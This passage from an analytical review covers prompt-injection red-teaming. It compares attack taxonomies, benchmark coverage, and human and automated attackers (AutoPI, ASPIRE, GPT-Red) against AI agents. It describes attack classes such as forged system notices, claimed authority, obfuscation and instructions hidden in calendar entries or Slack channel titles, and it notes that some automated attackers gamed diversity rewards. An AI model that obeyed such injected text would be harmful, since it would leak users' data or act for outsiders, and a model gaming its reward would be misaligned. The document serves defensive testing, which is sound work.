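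They sorted the attacks into 507 narrow types, including 106 that no paper had mentioned, which they added by reasoning about possible threats. They then placed each type in a matrix of four targets by six techniques. The targets are safety training, the system and its tools, private information, and the availability of the service. The techniques differ in the defence they get past. For instance, obfuscation gets past input filters, and indirect injection gets past the boundary between trusted and untrusted text.

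The email is hard to place in this matrix. It arrives through untrusted text, which suggests indirect injection, but it also uses persuasion. To classify an attack's target, Iyer and colleagues separate attacks on safety training, which succeed through harmful output, from attacks on tools, which need the model to act. Their rule doesn't cover cases where the model acts in order to leak information. They list no attack type in the cell for stealing information by indirect injection and call this a gap in the literature, yet they mapped two benchmarks to that cell. They seem to have put similar attacks in different rows at different stages of the work.

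Two people classified the same 115 attacks and chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. A second language model reclassified 200 attacks, and its labels matched the first model's on the target for 94.5% of them but on the whole cell for only 80.5%. Techniques were evidently harder to classify consistently than targets, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count techniques.

The three main benchmarks in the study cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench covers four, two only partly, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents, share the other two. None of the benchmarks includes attacks on availability, although published attacks of this kind have made models produce 46 times as many tokens as normal.

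The result looks very different when counted by attack type. The six cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or 81%, because research has concentrated on the area that HarmBench covers. Neither figure is the share of attacks tested, since a benchmark counts as covering a cell if it tries a single type in it, and the fullest cell has 125 types.

### Why a list of harms is not enough

Many companies organise their safety policies by harm, and a red team that plans its attacks from the same list can miss whole classes of attack. The ASB benchmark, for example, contains 400 different malicious requests, each involving a different tool, and words every request in the same five ways. Those wordings use only two of PIAtlas's six classes, so the resulting 2,000 attacks include no persuasion, role-play or disguised text. A team that counted requests might never notice that these classes were missing.

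Knowing the harm also doesn't tell the developer what to repair. Suppose the email assistant leaks the meeting notes. The repair depends on how the attacker caused the leak. If the attacker disguised the words, the developer could decode incoming text before checking it. If the attacker forged a system notice, the developer could mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart. If the attacker claimed to be the manager, the assistant would need some way to verify that claim outside the email. Iyer and colleagues record target and technique on separate axes, though some attacks are hard to place on them.

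### How PIAtlas arrives at six classes

Many lists of attack methods begin with known attacks and group those that look alike. Damianakis and Psounis instead based their classes on how a model handles an instruction. They held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. In their simplified account, a model makes six decisions about an instruction it finds. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part defines one class of attack.

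| The model's decision | Part of the text | Class | What the attacker does | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Legibility | Obfuscation | Changes the form of the words but keeps their meaning | 8 |
| Decide where it came from | Apparent source | Structural spoofing | Imitates the format of a trusted part of the conversation | 5 |
| Recognise an instruction and rank it against others | The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation | Gives a command, or changes how it ranks or fits with other commands | 7 |
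| Weigh the reasons to comply | The reason given | Social engineering | Offers a reason, such as authority or urgency | 7 |
| Judge the request in its situation | The situation | Scenario framing | Gives the model a different role or an imagined setting | 4 |
| Choose how to respond | Form of the response | Output coercion | Restricts the form that the answer may take | 3 |

Damianakis and Psounis divide each class into techniques by a single criterion, such as the principle of persuasion for social engineering. The resulting 34 techniques take recognisable forms in published attacks, and the taxonomy lists 131 of these as sub-techniques. The sub-techniques are meant as illustrations, so a team that tried all 131 would still not have exhausted the techniques.

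The taxonomy deliberately leaves out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker found the wording. An instruction inside a picture is classified by its words, and a string produced by a search program is classified by its appearance. The taxonomy also excludes jailbreaks when there are no operator or user instructions to override. A score of six out of six would therefore measure coverage of the ways to write a prompt injection, not of attacks on AI systems in general.

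Damianakis and Psounis give three reasons for using six classes. The six parts seem to include everything an attacker can change once the request is fixed. Each part can change while the other five stay the same, so no class is redundant. Finer divisions would describe how an attacker changes a part, which is what techniques are for, and coarser ones would combine parts that attackers change separately. OpenAI's published rules for its models provide some outside support, since they include guidance on five of the six decisions, all except legibility.

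None of this shows that a model makes six separate decisions. Damianakis and Psounis call the classes a heuristic approximation and accept that merging social engineering with scenario framing would also make sense. That merger would raise the coverage of a team that had tested everything except scenario framing from five classes of six, or 83%, to five of five.

### Hard cases and new classes

People who apply PIAtlas check a text for each class in a fixed order. They decode any disguised words first, because the other checks need the decoded text, and check for instruction manipulation last. Every injection contains an instruction, so a text that matches no other class still goes in that one. As a result, almost every attack is labelled as instruction manipulation, and when a test covers two classes, one of them is usually this label, which the test would have received anyway.

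Short rules settle the cases that are easily confused. Claiming authority through forged formatting is structural spoofing, while making the same claim in prose is social engineering. Giving the model a role is scenario framing, but an attacker who claims a role is using social engineering. Insisting that a message is important counts as instruction manipulation, unless the attacker does so by citing a real deadline or threat, which makes it social engineering.

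A new class must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, and it must not fit into an existing class as a technique. It must also recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents and call for a different kind of defence. Damianakis and Psounis would merge two classes if models made the two corresponding decisions as one, or if every technique in one class would work the same way in the other.

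These conditions keep the list stable but make it slow to change. If a red team discovers a new mechanism, it can't be added until others report it too. Read strictly, the fourth condition would even exclude a mechanism that nobody can defend against. Such an attack might be the team's most important finding, so a coverage map that uses PIAtlas should have a row for attacks the list doesn't cover.

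### The comparison with earlier schemes

To check whether six classes are enough, Damianakis and Psounis reviewed all 1,488 categories in the 44 earlier schemes. They placed 779 in at least one class and decided that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. They found none that needed a seventh class. They also found that the earlier schemes cover the six classes unevenly. Of the 29 schemes they compared in most detail, only eight have a category for structural spoofing.

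The comparison is weaker evidence than the total suggests. The two researchers placed the categories themselves, and they set aside 48% of them as belonging to another axis. Someone who divided the axes differently might find a seventh class among those, such as the slow escalation of a conversation over many turns. PIAtlas treats each step as social engineering and the sequence of turns as delivery. A team could therefore cover all six classes without testing any multi-turn conversations.

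In real incidents, an attack's success also depends heavily on how it is delivered. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed prompt injections from 2024 to 2026. All 13 used instruction manipulation, five used structural spoofing, and none needed more than three classes. Much of the ingenuity went into getting the text to the model or hiding it from people. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, an email could make the assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything. A coverage map that recorded attack classes but not attack surfaces would miss most of what made these attacks work.

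Damianakis and Psounis also looked for the classes in the texts themselves. They instructed an encoder to represent each attack's rhetorical strategy rather than its topic, then clustered the embeddings without using any labels. The clusters matched the PIAtlas labels with a score of 0.51, where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Sorting the attacks by source benchmark scored 0.40. Without ASB, the scores were 0.37 and 0.32, respectively.

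In a coarser grouping, only 0.3% of pairs of attacks from different benchmarks fell in the same group, even when both attacks used the same technique. The labels capture something in the wording, but each benchmark's style also has a strong influence. AutoPI relies on the conjecture that each technique occupies its own region of the space of attacks, but there is still no good evidence for it.

### What benchmarks test and what attackers try

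In the largest part of the study, Damianakis and Psounis applied PIAtlas to existing attacks. They combined 20 public datasets and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions, slightly more than the number removed. They then labelled 8,663 templates, which are attack texts with the specific request removed where possible. Of these, 4,663 came from 13 benchmarks. The other 4,000 were a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences.

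The table gives the percentage of templates that use each class. The first four columns are agent benchmarks on which researchers commonly test defences.

| Class | ASB | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | All 13 benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Structural spoofing | 40 | 20 | 94 | 82 | 35 | 76 |
| Obfuscation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 69 |
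| Social engineering | 0 | 0 | 89 | 64 | 29 | 67 |
| Scenario framing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Output coercion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If a class counts as covered when at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it, ASB and InjecAgent each cover two classes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn each cover four. None of these four benchmarks has a template with scenario framing. A defence that does well on one of them has been tested against only some of the ways to write a prompt injection. Only two of the 13 benchmarks cover all six classes with real injections, and both are small, with 154 and 20 templates.

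The typical benchmark template combines three techniques from two classes, and 77% of benchmark templates use only one or two classes. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks combine several techniques but few mechanisms. This conclusion fits the benchmarks better than the contest, where people had to get past a live defence. Only 23% of contest templates used one or two classes, and the rest used three or more. Across all 8,663 templates, about 52% used one or two.

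The contestants also used structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering much more often than the benchmarks do. The difference for obfuscation is the most convincing because it holds against each of the four agent benchmarks. The difference for social engineering is largely due to ASB, which supplies 43% of the benchmark templates and uses no social engineering. Without ASB, the benchmark figure would rise from 29% to about 52%, much closer to the contest's 67%. AgentDojo uses both structural spoofing and social engineering more often than the contestants did.

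These percentages count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Only 1.4% of the contest's distinct submissions achieved their aim. The assistant's defences included programs that scanned incoming text for attacks, which may have encouraged participants to disguise their text. In the 13 real incidents, by contrast, only one attack relied on obfuscation in its main form.

Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks cover every attack class, with extra examples of obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion, and include attacks by people who can adapt to a defence. The contest supports adding obfuscation but offers little support for adding scenario framing, which was less common in the contest than in the benchmarks. A better reason to include scenario framing is that a benchmark with no examples of it gives no information about how a model would respond to it.

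### Whether other people would assign the same labels

All these percentages depend on labels that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, assigned to the templates. The model had to quote the words that showed each technique, and over 99.5% of the quotations were exact. To check the labels, Damianakis classified 300 of the templates without seeing the model's answers or the names of the datasets. The two sets of labels had agreement scores of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques.

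The score is twice the number of labels in common, divided by the total number of labels on both sides. Across the 300 templates the model assigned 800 class labels and Damianakis assigned 776. The published figures imply that 767 of them matched, so the score for classes is

2 × 767 / (800 + 776) ≈ 0.97.

The score gives credit for partial matches, so it is higher than the share of templates on which the two labellers agreed completely. They chose identical sets of classes for 87.3% of the templates and identical sets of techniques for only 56%. The high agreement on instruction manipulation means little, because two labellers who each gave that label to 98% of templates at random would agree about 96% of the time.

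The more serious limitation is that the only human labeller was the taxonomy's first author. The comparison shows that a language model can apply the written rules much as one of their authors does, but not that two people from different red teams would agree, which a shared coverage map requires. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that they can't measure agreement between people. They also report no agreement figure for the sub-techniques, which neither the model nor Damianakis labelled.

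Labelling errors matter little for the main comparisons. Damianakis and Psounis used the human labels to correct the percentages, and the largest change reduced the contest's figure for social engineering from 67% to 59%. Errors affect coverage counts more, because one label can decide whether a class appears at all. When the model reported obfuscation in the 300 templates, Damianakis disagreed about 11% of the time. AgentDyn has only 11 templates, and only one of them is labelled as obfuscation. If that label is wrong, the benchmark covers three classes instead of four.

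## Generating scenarios from a taxonomy

A red team can turn a taxonomy into tests that somebody can run by filling in a template. For the email assistant, the template might be "use [attack class] through [attack surface] to cause [harm]". Four attack classes, two surfaces and three harms give 24 instructions, one for each cell of the coverage map. Three of them involve role-play in an incoming email, which neither Team A nor Team B tried.

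The team then has to divide its attempts among the 24 instructions, one for each cell. With 240 attempts, it could follow each instruction ten times. If it has only 24, drawing an instruction at random each time will miss 24 × (23/24)^24 ≈ 9 cells on average, whereas working through the list in order will miss none.

### Assembled instructions for people

In January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tried this approach with 225 people, who held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. As *STAR* describes, a program assembled each instruction from up to five parameters:

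- the rule in the company's content policy that the model should break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group defined by race, gender or both.

The researchers paid participants for their time, so participants had no incentive to rush. Conversations averaged about 16 turns, compared with the usual one to four in Anthropic's crowd exercise.

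None of the five parameters is an attack class. The second sets how hard the red-teamer should push but not which method to use, so a person could have used flattery in every conversation and still followed every instruction. The design therefore controls coverage of harms, uses and groups, but not of attack methods. Adding a parameter for attack class would be easy in principle, but the researchers warn that people can only keep so many requirements in mind at once.

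To compare the results with earlier exercises, the researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each of three sources: their own project, Anthropic's 2022 exercise and the DEF CON event. They added real conversations in which users had flagged the model's behaviour as undesirable. They then converted all the conversations to embeddings and sorted them into 20 clusters by subject.

*STAR* describes its conversations as less clustered than those in the Anthropic and DEF CON datasets in one place, and as similarly clustered in another. The published counts don't support the first description. The three largest clusters hold 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The assembled instructions did control where the clusters fell. STAR's largest were gender bias, racism and medical topics, which its instructions had asked for. In the other two exercises, which had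 more open-ended instructions, people concentrated on subjects the organisers had not singled out, such as help with malicious acts in Anthropic's data and passwords in DEF CON's. People who were free to attack anything did not reliably cover a wider range of subjects than people given detailed instructions. But this compares existing datasets, which differed in their models, participants and pay as well as their instructions.

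Two clusters, one on advice and recommendations and the other on images and software, held 44% of the real conversations that users had flagged, but only about 1% of the conversations from each of the three red-teaming exercises. Users flag replies for many reasons, including unhelpful refusals, and some had uploaded files, which the STAR participants couldn't do. Even so, a team that generates its tests from a list of policy rules will find few problems that the rules don't mention.

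Within the area they chose, the researchers spread attacks fairly evenly over the demographic groups, as they had intended, except for three groups from which they could not recruit enough people. This let them look for failures that involve a particular combination of traits. How often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes about, say, Black women could not be predicted from its results for race and gender separately (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes), so a report with one column for race and another for gender would have hidden the effect of the combination. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

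Testing combinations requires many conversations. If each combination needs 50 conversations for a reliable result, 15 combinations of race and gender need 750, and adding four age groups raises the total to 3,000. The researchers therefore limited the number of combinations.

They also tested whether people are better at attacking a model over their own demographic group. Half of the attacks on each group came from its members, and these were not significantly more successful than the rest. But annotators from the targeted group marked 50% of the hate speech conversations as breaking the rule, compared with 41% for other annotators. A cell's success rate can therefore depend on who judges the conversations, even when everyone follows the same generated instructions.

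The researchers accept that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise when a program tells them what to do, and suggest that they treat the instructions as starting points. Anthropic's staff came across role-play while experimenting, and a strict assignment would have given them less opportunity to experiment.

### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

Software can follow far more instructions than a person can. An early example is Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method for finding jailbreaks. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it uses a grid with risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other, and looks for an attack for every cell. *STAR* classes it as a quality-diversity search, which looks for a good example of each kind instead of the single best example overall. Repeated success in one cell doesn't fill the others, so the search has to move on. However, people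 define the axes by hand, and the search can't cover a risk category or attack style that they left out.

Most automated attackers have no grid and receive a reward for each success. Suppose such an attacker starts by trying four attack classes equally often. Forged authority works 40% of the time and the other three work 10% of the time. In a simplified model of training, each round multiplies a class's share of the attempts by its success rate s, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After n rounds, the share of class i is

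sᵢⁿ / (s₁ⁿ + s₂ⁿ + s₃ⁿ + s₄ⁿ).

Forged authority's share of attacks rises from 25% to 57% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The other classes still work as well as they did at the start, but the attacker now rarely uses them. Real training is more complicated, but it also narrows the range of attacks.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran into this problem while building an automated attacker. The company trained the attacker by reinforcement learning against models that were learning to resist it. In early experiments with a single opponent, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against an opponent that didn't learn also made it more likely to repeat itself and less effective against other models.

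Wallace and colleagues addressed this by using many opponents with different strengths, so that no single attack would beat them all and the attacker would have to look for each one's weakness. In one experiment, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, then replayed the attacks that had beaten one model against the other eight. The attacks often failed, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had found varied strategies. That conclusion is uncertain, because attacks of the same class could also fail on other models if each was tuned to the model it beat.

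Wallace and colleagues read examples of the finished attacker's attacks and found them highly varied, but they don't report how many classes of attack it used. In a re-creation of a public competition, the attacker broke more scenarios than the human competitors had, though the researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses. They also found that it follows general guidance about strategy well, so a red team could presumably direct it through a taxonomy one class at a time.

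Google instead changed how it rewards its automated red-teamer. A search rewarded only for success keeps returning to what has already worked, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as cited by Damianakis and Psounis. Google therefore rewards fundamentally different manipulation techniques, not new wordings of old ones. Damianakis and Psounis add that Google has published neither its list of strategies nor any coverage figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the new reward helped. Such a reward also has to be hard to cheat. In other work they cite, attackers rewarded for variety learned to raise their scores by changing capitalisation and adding irrelevant text.

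A third approach assigns the two aims to separate programs. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that tests AI agents for prompt injection. Its Explore expert looks for new kinds of failure, while its Exploit expert repairs attacks that nearly worked and extends those that did. He, Mitra and colleagues count a vulnerability as distinct if it has a new combination of consequence, method and place of injection. They ran the system with each expert alone and with both together.

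| Search | Attack success rate | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Choosing between the first two searches by success rate would favour the one that found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. The experiment's design partly explains the contrast, because the Exploit expert on its own could work only with candidates from an initial survey of the agent. A familiar method used in a new place also counts as another vulnerability, so 81 vulnerabilities don't amount to 81 methods. If each expert kept its usual quota of eight proposals per round, the combined search also had twice as many tests as either expert alone.

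The same distinction affects how defences rank. He and colleagues added three defences to the agent in turn. PI-Guard reduced the success rate most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, and MELON reduced it least, to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis report that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities and PI-Guard only 12.5%, and that none of the three defences reduced the number of injection methods that worked. A developer who looked only at success rates might therefore have discarded MELON.

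### How AutoPI works through a taxonomy

AutoPI tests more directly whether a taxonomy can widen a search. Damianakis and Psounis built it to cover every entry in their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, for every scenario it attacks. Each scenario pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising an article, with something the attacker wants the agent to do instead.

The search has three stages. AutoPI first tries a fixed text, called a seed, which can come from the benchmark. It then sweeps the taxonomy, asking a language model for one injection based on each of the 132 sub-techniques. If nothing has worked, it goes back to the failed injections and asks for up to three variations on each. The same model also diagnoses why each attempt failed, and its diagnosis guides the next variation. The most it can make is

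1 + 132 × (1 + 3) = 529 attempts per scenario.

The search stops at the first success, which saves computing time but gives the order of the sweep some influence over the results. Damianakis and Psounis put the techniques they thought most likely to work first and most forms of obfuscation near the end, so later techniques are tried only in scenarios where the earlier ones have failed. A technique may be missing from the results because it was ineffective or because it came too late in the order.

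To measure success coverage, they labelled the first successful injection in each scenario after the run. They gave the text to Claude Opus 5.5 in three separate calls, without saying which attacker had produced it or which sub-technique AutoPI had requested. A technique counted if at least two of the three calls identified it. Labelling was needed because only 97 of the 132 labelled successes from the sweep (73%) showed the requested sub-technique, and 112 (85%) showed at least the right class.

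Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other automated attackers. Climbing the Hill uses reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the test, and AutoDojo uses a language model to improve its injections against each target. The table shows results against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work.

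| Attacker | Techniques, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep and variations | 31 | 22.9 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, sweep only | 26 | 21.3 | 24.4% |
| AutoPI, variations on the seed only | 20 | 14.9 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | – |

The last column compares runs that used no more computing power than AutoPI's full search, counting any training beforehand. It has no figure for AutoDojo, which doesn't support the hardest part of the benchmark. The technique counts come from longer runs in which the three rivals could make more attempts, so the limit on computing power doesn't explain their narrower range of techniques.

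AutoPI's full search succeeded with 31 techniques, compared with 22 for the best rival, although Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. A developer who trained a model on those successes would give it hundreds of examples of such claims to resist, but no fictional stories.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of jailbreaks in which models resisted unfamiliar attacks better when the same number of training examples covered more attack skills. They have not yet trained a model on AutoPI's output.

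Two versions of AutoPI give the cleanest comparison because they share the same attacking model, target and seed. Given 529 attempts per scenario, the version that only varied the seed broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 techniques, and the full search broke 42.9% using 31. By the hundredth attempt, the seed-only version had found all 20 of its techniques, while the full search had found 24 and went on to find more. Of the seed-only version's successes, 99% kept at least one technique from the seed. The full search's wider range of techniques therefore comes from the way it searched, not from a more capable attacking model.

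A red team can run both searches, which together broke 70.6% of the scenarios and used 32 techniques. The rivals succeeded with three techniques that AutoPI's full search missed, and the full search succeeded with six that the rivals missed. Across all four attackers, each of the taxonomy's 34 techniques appeared in at least one successful attack on this model.

AutoPI specifies only one sub-technique at a time, though real attackers often combine several. Testing every pair would take 8,646 injections per scenario, and testing every group of three would take 374,660, not counting variations. A team that wants to test combinations will have to choose among them, so part of the test will again depend on judgement.

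### Smaller samples and a stronger target

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique, so the table also compares the attackers at 98 successes each. Damianakis and Psounis drew many random sets of 98 successes and averaged the number of techniques in them. With this adjustment, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5.

Part of the reason is that about a quarter of AutoPI's successes came from the seed, which always uses the same few techniques. When Damianakis and Psounis left out the scenarios the seed breaks and compared 132 successes from each method, AutoPI's lead widened again, to 26.0 techniques against 20.8.

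PIMiner also uses more techniques in each injection. This gives it an advantage in small samples, since one success can add five techniques to the count. But when an injection with five techniques works, the result doesn't show which of them were necessary. AutoPI's shorter injections get fewer labels but give clearer evidence about each technique.

This difference is largest on IPI Arena, which has only 41 scenarios. AutoPI's full search broke 14 of them, PIMiner 16 and Climbing the Hill 15. In samples of eight successes, AutoPI showed 8.8 techniques on average, compared with 16.9 for PIMiner and 13.5 for Climbing the Hill. PIMiner's injections there carried 5.2 technique labels each and AutoPI's 1.6. PIMiner also leads on AgentDojo in samples of eight successes, by 14.3 techniques to 10.1, and AutoPI leads there only from about 60 successes onwards. The IPI Arena result is therefore compatible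 with the AgentDojo one, but it is not independent evidence that AutoPI covers more techniques.

AutoPI also failed to complete its sweep on IPI Arena. In 24% of the sweep's attempts, the attacking model returned nothing usable because it refused to help with some of the goals. Planning to test every entry in a taxonomy doesn't guarantee that every entry gets tested, so a red team that reported the plan as its attempted coverage would have overstated what it did.

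The results against Claude Haiku 5.5 are too sparse to rank the attackers. Out of 97 AgentDojo scenarios, AutoPI's full search broke six, Climbing the Hill and PIMiner five each, and the seed alone four. Damianakis and Psounis describe AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', a difference of one or two scenarios. Its successes covered five of the six PIAtlas classes, compared with four for Climbing the Hill and one for AutoDojo, but a single injection can add several classes. The test does show that Haiku 5.5 resisted up to 529 attempts in each of the other 91 scenarios. To record this resistance, a red team would need to report which techniques it tried as well as which ones worked.

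### Scoring a search with the list that guided it

PIAtlas supplied both AutoPI's instructions and the categories used to score it. This circularity could favour AutoPI in two ways. A rival gets no credit for discovering a method missing from PIAtlas, and AutoPI is never instructed to look for one. The attacking and labelling models are also given the same definitions, so AutoPI's injections may match them unusually well and be easier to recognise.

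Damianakis and Psounis hid the attacker's identity and AutoPI's requests from the labelling model. This prevents the model from crediting AutoPI for techniques that were requested but not used, but it can't correct for the shared definitions. They also compared results at equal sample sizes, which removes any advantage from having more successes. That comparison still counts PIAtlas techniques, so it doesn't address the circularity.

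Their only check that doesn't use the taxonomy measures how far apart the attacks' embeddings are. Over equal samples from all the scenarios, the average distance between attacks was 0.47 for AutoPI, 0.45 for PIMiner, 0.32 for Climbing the Hill and 0.26 for AutoDojo. With a second encoder, PIMiner had the largest average distance, at 0.53, and AutoPI's was at most 0.50. On the scenarios that the seed doesn't break, AutoPI had the largest distance with both encoders. With the first encoder, its distance was 0.52, compared with 0.44 for PIMiner.

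AutoPI's attacks therefore seem more varied than those of two of its rivals under at least one measure that ignores the taxonomy. Its advantage over PIMiner is less certain, because it depends on the encoder and on whether the seed's successes count. The gap looks wider in the technique counts, 31 and 22, than in the embeddings.

A stronger check would be to label the same attacks with a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis did not write, such as the matrix that Iyer and colleagues built from 932 papers. If AutoPI still covered more classes, its breadth could not be due to PIAtlas alone. The generated attacks have been released, so others could relabel them without attacking any model again. Someone could also guide AutoPI with another taxonomy and score the results with PIAtlas. The software accepts other taxonomies if they describe how injections are built, but Damianakis and Psounis have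 not yet tried one.

Measuring whether more varied attacks make better training data would be more useful still. A developer could train one copy of a model on AutoPI's successful attacks and another on the same number of PIMiner's, then test both against attacks that came from neither. Whichever copy resisted more of them would have had the more useful training set, and this comparison wouldn't depend on the choice of taxonomy.

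### Starting from the system instead

AutoPI takes the attacker's goal and the place of injection from the benchmark, and PIAtlas leaves both out on purpose, so a red team needs another way to find them. Safety engineers face a similar problem in hazard analysis, where they start with a description of a system and work out how its parts could contribute to an accident.

ASPIRE begins in much the same way, though He and colleagues don't present it as hazard analysis. Before running any test, it reads the specification of the agent and its tools and makes two lists. The first covers the places where outsiders' text could enter, such as a mailbox or calendar, and the tools that read them. The second covers the harm the agent could do, based on which tools can change something, what the agent stores for later, and which outputs could expose private information. Joining the lists gives a set of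 possible paths from an outsider's text to a harmful result.

Suppose the email assistant reads messages and calendar invitations, and can send messages, delete them and save notes for future sessions. Two inputs and three actions give six paths to test. The 24-cell map that Teams A and B used has no row for calendar invitations and no column for deleting messages, so even a team that filled every cell would have missed most of these paths.

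As ASPIRE runs its tests, it marks each step along a path as untested, supported by evidence, blocked, dependent on some condition, or already well explored. In an example from He and colleagues, an agent read an attacker's calendar entry in all four tests and then sent an email in two of them. A confirmation step blocked another route, and nobody had yet tested whether the entry could alter the agent's stored memory. The red team can use this record to choose what to try next, and a developer can use it to see where an attack failed, though He and colleagues do not treat a failed attack as proof that a path is safe.

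When He and colleagues removed the map of paths from ASPIRE, its success rate fell from 52.4% to zero. With the map, ASPIRE's successful attacks reached every environment in which it could place text, and 98.4% of the tools. In one case it hid instructions in the title of a Slack channel that contained no messages, an entry point that a list of persuasive techniques would not suggest.

ASPIRE's high success rates are hard to compare with those of rival methods, which scored below 1% against the same agent. The rival methods had to use fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE could also choose the harmful result and write the innocent request that led the agent to the planted text. Its higher rates therefore don't show that it is a better attacker, though the extra freedom is useful to a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible.

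OpenAI generates attack scenarios from tasks it already uses to train its models, such as browsing, coding and handling email. Wallace and colleagues let the attacker alter one tool's output or a few files partway through a task. When OpenAI adds a new kind of training task, it can make new attack scenarios from it. The attacker may change only what a real outsider could plausibly reach, and automatic checks reject attacks that break this rule.

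A description of the system provides attack surfaces and harms, but it doesn't cover how an attacker would word the text. ASPIRE takes its methods from a stock of common tactics and adds others that a model devises for the particular agent. A red team could instead use a taxonomy such as PIAtlas and test each attack class along each path. With six paths and six classes, the email assistant would need 36 kinds of test. The list would still depend on an accurate description. If the developers had forgotten to mention that the assistant could also open attachments, none of the 36 tests would include one.

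## Whether a completed taxonomy shows that a system was well tested

Suppose a red team tests the email assistant against every class on its list and no attack succeeds. The developer would like to announce that the assistant is safe. Written out in full, the argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The classes on the list include every way in which the target can fail.
2. If every attempt in a class failed, the target is safe against that class.
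3. Different organisations label the same attack in the same way.
4. Every class can count equally towards the total.
5. The test still works when the developer knows the list.

The claim that the assistant is safe depends on the list being complete, the attempts being conclusive and the developer's preparations not having spoiled the test. Comparing the assistant with another company's product also requires consistent labels and a fair way of counting. None of these five premises is safe to assume, but a careful team can defend a weaker version of each.

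### A list that keeps growing

Damianakis and Psounis treat the completeness of PIAtlas as a hypothesis that a new attack could refute. Computer security has dealt with incomplete lists for much longer. MITRE's ATT&CK, the catalogue on which ATLAS is modelled, sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (what they want to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how they achieve it). It includes only behaviour observed in the real world, so MITRE's user guide, *Get Started*, advises users not to limit themselves to the list. Virkud, Inam and colleagues nevertheless report in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024) that the biggest misconception MITRE's staff said they saw was that ATT&CK covers every attack technique.

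An incomplete list can still be useful if its maintainers revise it under published rules, as PIAtlas proposes. A team that has tested every class on the list has at least not overlooked a widely known attack. But revision makes results harder to compare over time. Virkud and colleagues worked with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques for attacks on company networks. MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026 give 227 for version 20. A company that covered all 191 and then stopped would now cover at most 84%, even if its defences were as good as before.

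Reorganising a list causes more trouble than adding to it. According to MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Elastic, whose security software uses ATT&CK labels, relabelled the detection rules it supplies, but customers have to relabel their own by hand. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that they must decide for each rule whether the behaviour avoids detection or disables a defence. Stealth kept Defense Evasion's identification code, so a search for that code now returns old alerts, where it means Defense Evasion, and new ones, where it means Stealth. A red team that keeps the attacks themselves, and not only a row of ticks, could avoid this problem by relabelling the attacks whenever the list changes.

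### What a run of failures shows

Suppose forged authority works against the assistant 5% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is 0.95ⁿ. Twelve attempts, the number Team B made in each cell it tested, would miss the weakness 54% of the time. Forty attempts, Team A's number, would miss it 13% of the time. An attacker who sent the same email to 100 users would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

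Conversely, after n failed attempts in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Attempts, all failed | Chance of missing a 5% weakness | Success rate the result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 22% |
| 40 | 13% | 7% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | Less than 0.001% | 1% |

The invented results for Teams A and B contain both kinds of miss. Team B failed in all 12 attempts to get dangerous advice by persuasion in the chat box, but Team A succeeded in 15 of 40. Team A failed in all 40 attempts to get the same advice by role-play, but Team B succeeded in one of 12.

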